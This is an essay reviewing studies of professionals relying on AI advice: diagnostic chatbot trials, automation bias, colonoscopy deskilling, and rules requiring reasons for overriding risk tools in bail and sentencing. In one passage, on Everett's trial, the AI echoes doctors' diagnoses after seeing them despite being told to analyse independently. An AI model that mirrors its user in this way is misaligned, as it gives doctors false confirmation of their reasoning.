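Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) looked into the second possibility in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*. They read the chat logs from this trial and from a companion trial on treatment decisions, and interviewed 22 doctors who had used GPT-4 on similar cases. Fifteen of the 22 had pasted an entire case into the chatbot at least once, often because it took the least effort. Others typed short queries, sometimes to check an idea they already had. One doctor preferred to write a summary of the case because pasting it felt like handing over all the thinking. None of these approaches was associated with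 higher scores, so giving GPT-4 too little of the case does not seem to explain the gap.

Siden and colleagues studied what doctors typed to GPT-4 but did not analyse its replies, so nobody knows how much of its text ended up in the grids. The doctors' answers and most of the logs still exist, so someone could compare them.

The companion trial had a more positive result. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 92 doctors on decisions about patient care, which often have no single right answer. For example, a doctor who finds a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung might order a biopsy at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, but only repeat the scans if the patient doesn't have long to live. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and doctors without it 35.7%, a gain of 6.5 points after adjustment. Scores well below 100% are expected,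 because expert panels had listed every answer they thought reasonable and few people would think of them all. *Nature Medicine* later published the trial as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*.

With AI advice, doctors gained 6.2 points on questions that depended on the particular patient, and a smaller, statistically uncertain 3.3 points on general questions about treatment. This could mean that the advice made their answers more specific to the case, but Goh and colleagues accept that length alone might explain the gain. The graders gave credit for every reasonable point and took nothing off for wrong ones, which favored long answers like those GPT-4 writes.

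The assisted doctors also scored almost exactly the same as GPT-4 alone, which scored 43.7%. We would expect this if many of them had copied its answers, but doctors who thought hard about its suggestions could have reached the same score. They spent about two minutes longer on each case than doctors without GPT-4, which would be surprising if they were only pasting its answers. Goh and colleagues think that using the chatbot may have prompted doctors to pause and think. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the doctors could equally have spent the extra time checking what it wrote.

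### Trials since then

Later trials have mostly found clearer benefits. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using language models. Those given access to one scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course contributed to the difference. In *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, 249 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4o. Access to the model raised performance by 18 points in Kenya, 10.7 in Indonesia and 7.2 in the Netherlands.

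Everett and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was good enough but that Goh's doctors had lacked a good way of working with it. They wrote instructions that made GPT-4 compare its own analysis with the doctor's, set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. They tested this version with 70 doctors on the same six cases. Some saw the AI's diagnoses before writing anything. The others filled in the grid by themselves, then read the AI's response and could revise their answers.

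Doctors averaged 75% on their own, 82% after revising, and 85% when the AI answered first. The AI alone averaged 87%. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that doctors who revised gained about 1.3 out of 19 points per case. Nearly half of that gain came from the final diagnosis and the next steps, which carry only 4 of the 19 points, so their decisions improved proportionally more than their reasons did.

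Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who wrote out their own evidence before seeing the AI's. The two groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis, so the order of work apparently did not affect the grounds they gave. But the doctors who saw the AI's answer first had its evidence on the screen from the start, and the scores would not show whether some of them had adopted it as their own.

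Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' diagnoses influenced the AI. They had told the AI to analyse each case independently, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. If a doctor feels surer of her reasons because the AI agrees with her, the AI may only be repeating her opinion.

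Most studies closer to ordinary practice have not graded doctors' reasons. Korom and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool that warned them only when it detected a possible mistake. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, as judged by independent doctors, who did not rate the clinicians' explanations. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with AI and 62.3% without, but nobody asked them why they had chosen those diagnoses.

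The models in these trials are now old. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a study in which even o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024, found the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of early emergency cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for doctors. The model also scored close to the maximum for written clinical reasoning. Stronger models will probably raise doctors' scores further, but they also make those scores harder to interpret, because if the AI can fill in the grid almost perfectly, a doctor can get nearly full marks for reasons she has barely read.

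### When the suggested diagnosis is wrong

Wrong advice can show whether a doctor checks the AI's reasons or only repeats them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers offered half of them ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors inserted in three of the six cases. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises medical research.

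Doctors offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the second group's reasoning scores were about 28 points lower on the cases with errors.

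Qazi and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Twenty hours of training did not prevent it, but the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether training reduced the bias. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a nudge could reduce it in 72 doctors trained to use AI.

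The headline results give one score for the whole grid and another for the first-choice diagnosis, but none for the findings alone, so they don't show directly whether the doctors' grounds got worse or only their conclusions. If the graders weighted the parts as Goh's did, the final diagnosis would be worth about a tenth of the total, and an 18-point fall in its accuracy would explain only about 2 of the 14 lost points. The other 12 would have to come from the candidate diagnoses, the findings and the next steps. So the doctors' written grounds probably did get worse, but we can't say by how much.

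The trial also doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none, because every doctor in it had advice of some kind. The doctors who worked without AI in the other Pakistani trial scored 42.6%, far below the misled doctors' 73.3%. But they were different doctors and may have seen different cases, so the comparison proves little. A doctor whose AI is wrong half the time could well write better reasons, on average, than she would have written alone.

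Under Goh's marking scheme, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from the AI, along with a competent list of findings that fit it, keeps most of her marks. Dr Novak got 84% that way. The total may therefore understate how far bad advice has misled a doctor. A hospital that audits only the quality of its doctors' notes could miss the problem for the same reason.

### Whether the doctor holds the grounds she wrote

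If Dr Ahmed had pasted the case into a chatbot and copied its findings into his grid, he might have scored 18 or 19 without being any better able to discuss the patient than when he wrote "breathless".

One doctor in Everett's transcripts checked one of the AI's reasons against the case and rejected it instead of copying it. The AI had listed fever among the patient's findings. She objected that the case did not mention a fever, and the AI agreed, since the patient felt feverish but had a temperature of only 99.6°F. Her final grid would not show this check, because it would look the same as the grid of a doctor who had never seen the mistake.

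A study with real patients provides some evidence against widespread copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested whether a statistical classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not. The classifier did little better than chance. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not adopting the chatbot's content directly. That seems too strong, because the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the reports, or had copied conclusions they would otherwise have reached themselves.

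Researchers can detect copying better by putting deliberate errors in the AI's advice. If an invented finding appears only in that advice and then turns up in a doctor's grid, the doctor must have copied it without checking the case. Qazi and colleagues already had flawed advice and the doctors' answers to it, so counting copied errors might not require a new trial if some of the errors were in the findings.

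Even an exact count of copied phrases would not show whether a doctor can explain her decision, because she can copy a sentence and still understand it. A senior colleague could test this directly by going through her completed grid with her and asking why the swollen calf had not changed her mind. He would have to ask the same kind of questions of doctors who had worked without AI. Doctors already question trainees this way on ward rounds, so the method would be familiar.

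No published trial appears to have had doctors work with a language model for a while, then given them similar cases without it and graded the reasons they gave. Everett's second-opinion group comes closest, since those doctors filled in a grid alone, but they did so before they saw the AI's analysis. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) used the same order, asking medical students to rank diagnoses first by themselves and then with a chatbot.

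Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, looked for research on how doctors perform unaided after exposure to AI. Only one of the nine main studies in his review measured this. That study, of colonoscopy, measured how many growths doctors found rather than what they could explain. Sánchez selected his studies by judgment and worked alone, so he may have missed something. He also describes Goh's trial as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, overlooking Everett's. But a trial that questioned doctors about AI-assisted reasoning would have been hard to miss.

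### Radiologists whose tool gives no grounds

Unlike chatbots, which give reasons even when no one asks for them, many medical AI tools give none. A program that reads scans may mark a spot as suspicious or estimate a child's bone age without showing what led to the result. The radiologist who signs the report must still be able to defend it, if necessary in a malpractice case, and she can't take her reasons from the tool.

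Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed how radiologists used AI tools in three departments of a large American hospital. One department diagnosed breast cancer, another diagnosed lung cancer, and the third assessed bone age. In all three, the tool's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgment and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain.

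Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly worked the AI's results into their final judgments. They related the tool's findings to their own and reconciled the two when they differed, which Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogation practices. This took much extra effort from people who were already overstretched. Radiologists in the other two departments either ignored the tool or accepted its results without much reflection.

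These responses affect a radiologist's ability to give reasons in different ways. A radiologist who ignores the tool keeps whatever reasons she had before but loses any benefit from the advice. One who accepts the result without thinking about it can truthfully say only that the tool produced it, like the loan officer who refused the decorator because of a score of 540. The lung cancer radiologists could end up with a reason of their own that the AI had prompted. A radiologist who looks again at a spot the tool marked, and sees for herself what is wrong with it, can explain the finding without mentioning the tool.

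Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists at work but did not test their explanations, so the study doesn't show how well any of them would have defended a report. They also note that experts can't always explain their reasoning to each other, because much of what they know is hard to put into words. An experienced radiologist may be unable to say exactly how she recognises a tumour. But she can ask human colleagues what they saw and argue about it, whereas the tools in this hospital gave her no reasoning to question.

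A language model gives a doctor an explanation she can argue with, which should make its suggestion much easier to question but may also make questioning it seem less necessary. The radiologists in the lung cancer department had to work out why the tool might be right because they were given no explanation. A doctor using a chatbot can read a persuasive explanation in a few seconds, and has to decide for herself whether to check it against the patient's results.

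## Whether unaided skill fades with months of use

A doctor who copies a chatbot's findings into her notes one afternoon can presumably still list her own the next morning, but she might find it harder after a year of copying them every day. The trials that graded doctors' reasoning can't show whether this happens, because they covered only what doctors wrote in a single session.

Deskilling means losing a skill because a tool now does the task. To detect it, researchers have to compare people's unaided performance before and after a long period of using the tool. In medicine, they have mostly done this with colonoscopy, where doctors watch a screen for small growths in the colon.

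### The Polish colonoscopy study

Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, look mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish centres that had installed software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others, so doctors who used it regularly also kept working without it.

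In the three months before the AI software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the decrease is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call the result "a contested first signal" and list the main published objections. One is that the later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues answer that men tend to have more adenomas, so the shift towards men should have raised the rate. After they adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But they had no recorded reason for the examination in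 more than a third of cases, and they could not adjust for the missing reasons.

The missing withdrawal times seem to me a more serious gap, if one may put it that way of a number nobody wrote down.

Budzyń and colleagues' study lacks withdrawal times, which measure how long a doctor spends looking as she draws the camera out. These matter because doctors who hurry see less. Poland had suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres took more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies per three-month period rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully whether or not they had used AI. The researchers acknowledge both the missing data and the possible effect of the extra work.

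They also concede that 19 doctors is a small sample and that most did too few examinations to be judged individually. The fall was very uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, though chance could explain the men's drop. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which can happen simply because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three.

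Margondai and colleagues find it hard to reconcile a real loss of skill with the secondary outcomes, which did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, and the main measure fell by the same proportion. Doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but they find so few of these that the study could easily have missed a drop of a fifth.

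On days when doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the software was introduced. This drop is harder to explain by deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills AI had already weakened. But if detection fell both with and without AI, changes in the patients or the workload might explain much of the fall.

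In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers called it hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

### Later results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The Norwegian team expected doctors to learn something from AI that would last after they stopped using it.

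They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is a rougher measure than counting adenomas because it relies on the doctor's own estimate of size. The levels in the two countries therefore aren't comparable, but it is still useful to compare how they changed.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
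| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their rate afterwards was still higher than at the start, but the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the examinations. The three doctors who did the fewest examinations in the last phase had the lowest rates before AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That interval is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate.

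The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so two years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been averse to using it, and doctors who ignored the software would be unlikely to lose skill because of it.

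Pedersen and colleagues attribute the contrast with Poland to timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. On this account, any decline wears off once doctors stop using AI. They would have kept their skill but got out of the habit of using it fully.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms and tracked detection in both kinds of room for three years. Unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at it. The doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the team included developers of the software. Still, one contested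 study found a loss in unaided detection, and two later ones did not.

### Why missed polyps say little about reasons

None of these researchers asked doctors to explain anything. An endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma hasn't made a decision about it that she could justify. When she does see one, her reasons for removing it may be as good as ever.

An endoscopist may never have put into words much of what she uses to spot an adenoma. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, describes how medical students first learn diseases as explicit statements, which practice gradually turns into habits of perception and rapid recognition that guide a doctor's attention before she starts to analyse a case. A doctor could lose some of these habits and still explain every diagnosis she makes. If software always supplied the reasons for a diagnosis, she could also stop working them out herself, even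 with her habits intact.

Researchers draw different conclusions from aviation about which skills automation weakens. Margondai and colleagues report that it leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to the letters, cite other research in which automation weakened manual skills. If Margondai and colleagues are right, counting polyps could miss a decline in the thinking that produces reasons.

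A decline in detection might not be a bad sign. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, proposes that if software reliably watches for growths, doctors may put less effort into watching and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. The letter offers no measurements of this shift. If it happens, some doctors might get worse at detection while getting better at giving reasons.

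### Accountants without their software

Accounting is closer to reason-giving, because an accountant may have to justify a figure to a tax inspector. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish IT company that had used a specialised program for more than a decade to track fixed assets such as equipment. The program was ordinary automation, not AI. In 2015 the company decided to replace it with a general accounting system, and the accountants had to do many of the calculations by hand in spreadsheets. They had forgotten how to do several routine tasks and had to relearn them.

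Management apparently hadn't foreseen this. In iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila recalls that anyone employed as a fixed-asset accountant was expected to be able to do the work without the program. He and his colleagues call this kind of deskilling latent because it can stay hidden as long as the software runs.

The evidence comes from 18 interviews with 16 people, including staff at the firm that sold the program. In the first 13 interviews, only three people mentioned the program, and two of those worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody had tested the accountants before they started using the program, so the researchers relied on what people remembered being able to do.

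Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish knowing what a write-off is from knowing how to carry one out. An accountant could forget how to carry one out and still remember what it is. If an inspector asks her why a machine is worth €40,000 on the books, she can explain that machines lose value with age, but she can't say why the figure isn't €60,000 unless she can follow the calculation. Her reason is a good general one, but it isn't specific to the case and probably won't survive questioning. The researchers did not ask the accountants such questions, so this is only a plausible consequence of what they found.

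### Skills that never form

The accountants and the Polish doctors had once done the work themselves, but a new loan officer whose first file already includes a score and a drafted refusal has no earlier skill to lose. Germenis mentions the term "never-skilling" for trainees who start using AI so early that they never acquire basic competence.

The two problems need different comparisons. Researchers can compare an experienced officer with her own past performance. They have to compare a trainee with trainees who learned without AI, because she would normally improve anyway and could get better every month but still end up far behind them.

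The best-known experiment on this is by Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that they gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%.

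The engineers were professionals, but the code library was new to them, so the result concerns failing to learn a skill rather than losing one. The AI group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds that this group did not finish significantly faster, and that the engineers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. Those engineers chose to delegate, though, so they may have been weaker or less interested from the start.

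The quiz comes close to testing explanation, because a person who can't say why code fails would struggle to defend it to a colleague, even if she produced it ten minutes earlier. Unlike the quoting test in the ChatGPT essay study, it tested understanding. But nobody asked the engineers to justify the choices in their own code, and the whole experiment took place in one session.

Experiments on students cover a little more time, and their results conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, with 120 participants, people who had studied with unrestricted chatbot use scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided scores, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those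 who had it write text for them lost their gains when they had to work without it.

The most direct result on trainee doctors favours training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each performed after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They had trained with the same software that the Polish centres in Budzyń's study used. Orzeszko and colleagues think its frequent alerts taught trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

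This study included 6,000 patients, but it compared only three trainees with three others and did not assign them to their training at random. One unusually careful trainee could account for much of the difference. In the correspondence about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about the opposite effect, that trainees will wait for the software's markings and never learn to search systematically. Neither they nor Orzeszko and colleagues measured whether trainees could explain what they found.

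### The missing study

Research on doctors lacks a test of how well they explain their decisions without AI after months of using it, and research on other professions appears to lack one too. The design is fairly simple. Researchers would ask people to explain a set of cases without AI, give AI to a randomly chosen half of the participants for a long period, and then ask everyone to explain similar new cases without it.

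*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) is a small-scale test of whether unaided skill fades, using logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with the option of paying for AI help, then alone again, while a comparison group had no AI. From the first phase to the last, the average reward rate rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, by 1.66 where help was expensive and by 1.32 where it was cheap. All three groups improved on average, so without the comparison group AI would have appeared harmless. However, the statistical evidence for a difference between cheap help and no AI was weak, and logic puzzles are very different from decisions about patients or loans.

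Suppose a hospital group ran the full version with 200 doctors, half of them trainees. Each doctor would start by working through ten written cases, recording a diagnosis and the reasons for it, and then answering an examiner's questions. Half of the experienced doctors and half of the trainees would then get a chatbot for a year. At the end, all 200 would do ten new cases in the same way, and the graders and examiners would not know who had used the chatbot.

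The written grounds would show whether the doctors' reasons were specific, and the examiner would find out whether the doctors could defend them under questioning. The researchers could check whether the reasons matched what influenced the diagnoses by writing two versions of some cases that differ in one finding, such as a swollen calf. If doctors cite the calf as often as before but their diagnoses no longer depend on it, their stated reasons have become a less accurate account of how they decide. This comparison would work for a group of doctors but not for an individual doctor.

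A control group would have dealt with the main doubt about the Polish study, since a busy winter would have affected both groups alike. Testing everyone again a month after withdrawing the chatbot would show whether any decline wears off, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The researchers should also record how each doctor used the chatbot because, as Fan stresses, assigning people a tool does not determine how much thinking they hand over to it. An average could hide the difference between a doctor who argued with the chatbot and one who pasted its answers.

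The hardest part would be keeping the control group away from AI for a year, because its members could use a chatbot on their phones. Instead, the study could give every doctor the chatbot for some kinds of case and not others. For example, half the doctors could have it for chest complaints but not abdominal ones, and the other half could have the reverse. Each doctor would then serve as her own comparison. However, a habit of careful or careless reasoning picked up on one kind of case might carry over to the other, and the study would then understate the chatbot's effect.

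## Rules that ask for reasons only when a person disagrees with the advice

Suppose a bank's software recommends declining a decorator's loan application. The loan officer can accept the recommendation with one click, but to override it she has to type a justification that her manager may read. The bank can defend this rule because most files are routine and writing a note on every one would take hours. But the rule makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, and it leaves no human reason on file when she agrees.

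### What an override costs

Suppose the officer would give up 30 minutes to get this file right instead of wrong. She thinks there is a 55% chance that the recommendation is mistaken, so overriding it would raise her chance of being right from 45% to 55%. That gain is worth 10% of 30 minutes to her, or three minutes. Writing the justification would take six, so she clicks "accept".

In general, if *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *V* is what a correct decision is worth to her and *w* is the cost of writing, she overrides only when (2*p* − 1) × *V* is greater than *w*. With *V* at 30 minutes, the rule works out like this:

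| What she has to write | She overrides only if she is more than this sure the advice is wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| A few words to override (six seconds) | 50.2% |
| A three-minute note to override | 55% |
| A six-minute note to override | 60% |
| A ten-minute note to override | 67% |
| A six-minute note whatever she decides | 50% |

Having to write down reasons for overriding the AI's advice affects a person's decision most in cases she doesn't care much about. If she would give five hours of her time to get the file right, a six-minute note only raises how sure she must be that the advice is wrong from 50% to 51%. Blame can matter more than the note. If a mistaken override would hurt her twice as much as a mistaken agreement, she needs to be 67% sure before overriding, even with nothing to write.

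Suppose she handles 100 files under the six-minute rule. She agrees with the software on 80, is 55% sure it is wrong on 12, and is 80% sure it is wrong on 8. The bank will record 92 acceptances and 8 overrides. An auditor who reads the eight notes will probably find them well argued, because she only wrote one when she felt strongly. But he can't tell that she had doubts about 12 of the recommendations she accepted, or which of the other 80 she approved without examining their grounds. The four tests can't be applied to any of the 92 acceptances, because she wrote no reasons for them.

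If she had to write a note on every file, she would override all 20 recommendations she doubted, but the notes would take ten hours instead of 48 minutes. The calculation also assumes that she has already worked out how sure she is. An officer who expects to click "accept" anyway has little motive to work that out.

### Kentucky judges and a two-word reason

In Kentucky, judges could reject advice on bail by giving a very brief reason. After an arrest, a court employee called a pretrial officer would usually phone a judge, describe the case and report whether the defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. The judge would then decide on bail within minutes. The risk level came from a checklist that predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but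 it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that a judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason over the phone, and that a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The statute's own requirement for written reasons was narrower. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011) gave most defendants a $100 credit towards their bail for each day they spent in jail. Judges had to write down their reasons for denying release under that scheme, but the section did not require them to do so for every departure from the risk level. Another provision enacted with it required a written order when a judge refused to release certain drug defendants who were likely to get probation if convicted. In 2013 the state's supreme court went further and required written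 reasons from judges who imposed cash bail on low- or moderate-risk defendants.

Under the drug provision, judges must give reasons when a person stays in jail, whatever the checklist predicted. This is easier to justify than a rule that requires reasons only when judges disagree with the checklist, because a person in jail needs specific reasons to contest. In practice, the two kinds of rule mostly applied to the same cases. About 90% of the cases Albright studied were low or moderate risk, so a judge who set money bail was usually also overriding the recommendation.

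Albright analysed around 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Judges had the defendants' risk levels from the start, and the method of calculating them didn't change, so the recommendation added no new information about defendants. It still changed judges' decisions, raising the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half.

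Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shields judges from some of the blame when a release goes wrong. In a simple version of the model, suppose a judge faces a penalty of 10 units for jailing someone and a reputational penalty of 80 units if a released defendant commits a new crime. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, its expected penalty is 5 units, so the judge will waive bail only when the chance of a new crime is below 6.25%. Now suppose the recommendation halves the reputational penalty to 40 units, because the judge can put some of the blame on the legislature. The cut-off doubles to 12.5%. A judge who puts the chance of a new crime at 10% will then switch from money bail to release, even though their opinion of the defendant hasn't improved.

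This judge's actual reason would be the political cover. Some judges come close to saying so. Albright quotes a report that judges in New York City, where lawmakers had also changed the bail rules, routinely said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. Such a statement may well pass the matching test, but it gives no information about the defendant.

The data fit this explanation without proving it. Some judges may simply have thought they should do what the legislature asked. The recommendation and the need to give a reason for overriding it also took effect at the same time, so Albright's comparison can't separate their effects.

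### How often judges overrode the recommendation anyway

Kentucky judges often overruled the default of waiving money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The median judge waived it for only 37% of these defendants. Some judges waived it for more than 70%, and others almost never did. After the law took effect, the release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its level before the law. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the rate by 37 points, with nearly all of these defendants released without paying.

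These figures are compatible with Albright's larger effect, because Albright measured how judges set bail rather than how many defendants got out of jail. Some defendants who once paid for their release would now have been released without paying, which changes Albright's measure but not the release rate. In a separate analysis covering a longer period, Stevenson studied more than 1.5 million Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016. She found that release rates rose after the 2011 law and again when the state adopted a new risk tool in 2013, but judges gradually returned to their old habits both times.

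Given the table above, this is roughly what one would expect from a six-second reason. Judges also had a strong motive to override. Stevenson and Doleac point out that voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but may not notice when a judge jails someone harmless. Kentucky's judges are elected. In New Jersey, where governors who supported bail reform appoint the judges, jail populations fell steeply after the state introduced a risk tool as part of a wider reform.

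The Kentucky rule produced a large number of stated reasons for overrides, but many must have been nearly worthless. Even after the 2013 order, some judges wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". Those words fit any defendant a judge wants to hold, so they aren't specific to the case. They also closely match the statute, which lets a judge deny the jail credit to anyone found to be a flight risk or a danger to others, so a judge who writes them is stating a conclusion without giving grounds for it.

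Albright found that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same risk score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Better grounds might have helped a reviewing court tell whether those judges were responding to facts about the defendants, to local politics or to race, which "flight risk" doesn't show. Under a later bill in the Kentucky General Assembly, judges who denied release would have to give reasons "specific to the defendant". That wording addresses boilerplate, but a judge who released someone because the risk level was low would still not have to give reasons.

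### Virginia judges, who needed no reason

Since 2002 Virginia has used a short risk-scoring sheet to identify low-risk people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences and to recommend alternatives, such as probation, to the prison or jail term in the sentencing guidelines. Judges have to give a reason when they depart from the guidelines. Ignoring the risk score doesn't count as a departure, so a judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison under the guidelines doesn't have to explain why.

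Judges did this often. In fiscal year 2016, 42% of the 3,396 offenders who scored as low risk received an alternative sentence. Individual judges' rates ranged from 7% to 85%. Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of eligible offenders diverted from prison or jail fell only from 34% to 33% when the tool went statewide.

In the winter of 2017–18, 85 of Virginia's 161 circuit court judges answered an anonymous postal survey. About half said they always or almost always considered the score in these cases, and another third said they usually did. About half gave it the same weight as their own experience, and a third relied mainly on experience. One judge who paid the worksheets little attention likened using them to going to psychics.

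The survey also covered a rule very like the bank's, which would require judges to write down a reason for refusing a low-risk offender an alternative sentence. Six in ten judges thought the rule would lead to more alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed it. One judge estimated that the explanation would take three to ten minutes per sentencing, which is the source of the range in the table. These are judges' predictions, so they don't show that the rule would work, only that most of the judges expected a small amount of writing to change decisions about prison.

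Seven in ten judges also rated the treatment programmes and other alternatives in their area as less than adequate. One described a thirteen-week wait for a first mental health interview. Sentencing data partly supported them, since judges in areas with more treatment available gave more alternative sentences. A judge who refuses probation because the county has no drug treatment has a good reason that the legislature could act on. But nobody asked for that reason, so it isn't in the sentencing record, and a reader of the record can't distinguish this judge from the one who compared risk scores to psychics.

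Virginia and Kentucky are hard to compare directly because Virginia's judges were sentencing people and Kentucky's were setting bail. But overrides were common in both states, and in *Man and Machine*, a review of mostly American research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) also conclude that judges often override risk tools. They add that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that little is known about when overrides make decisions better or worse. They did not set out to find every study.

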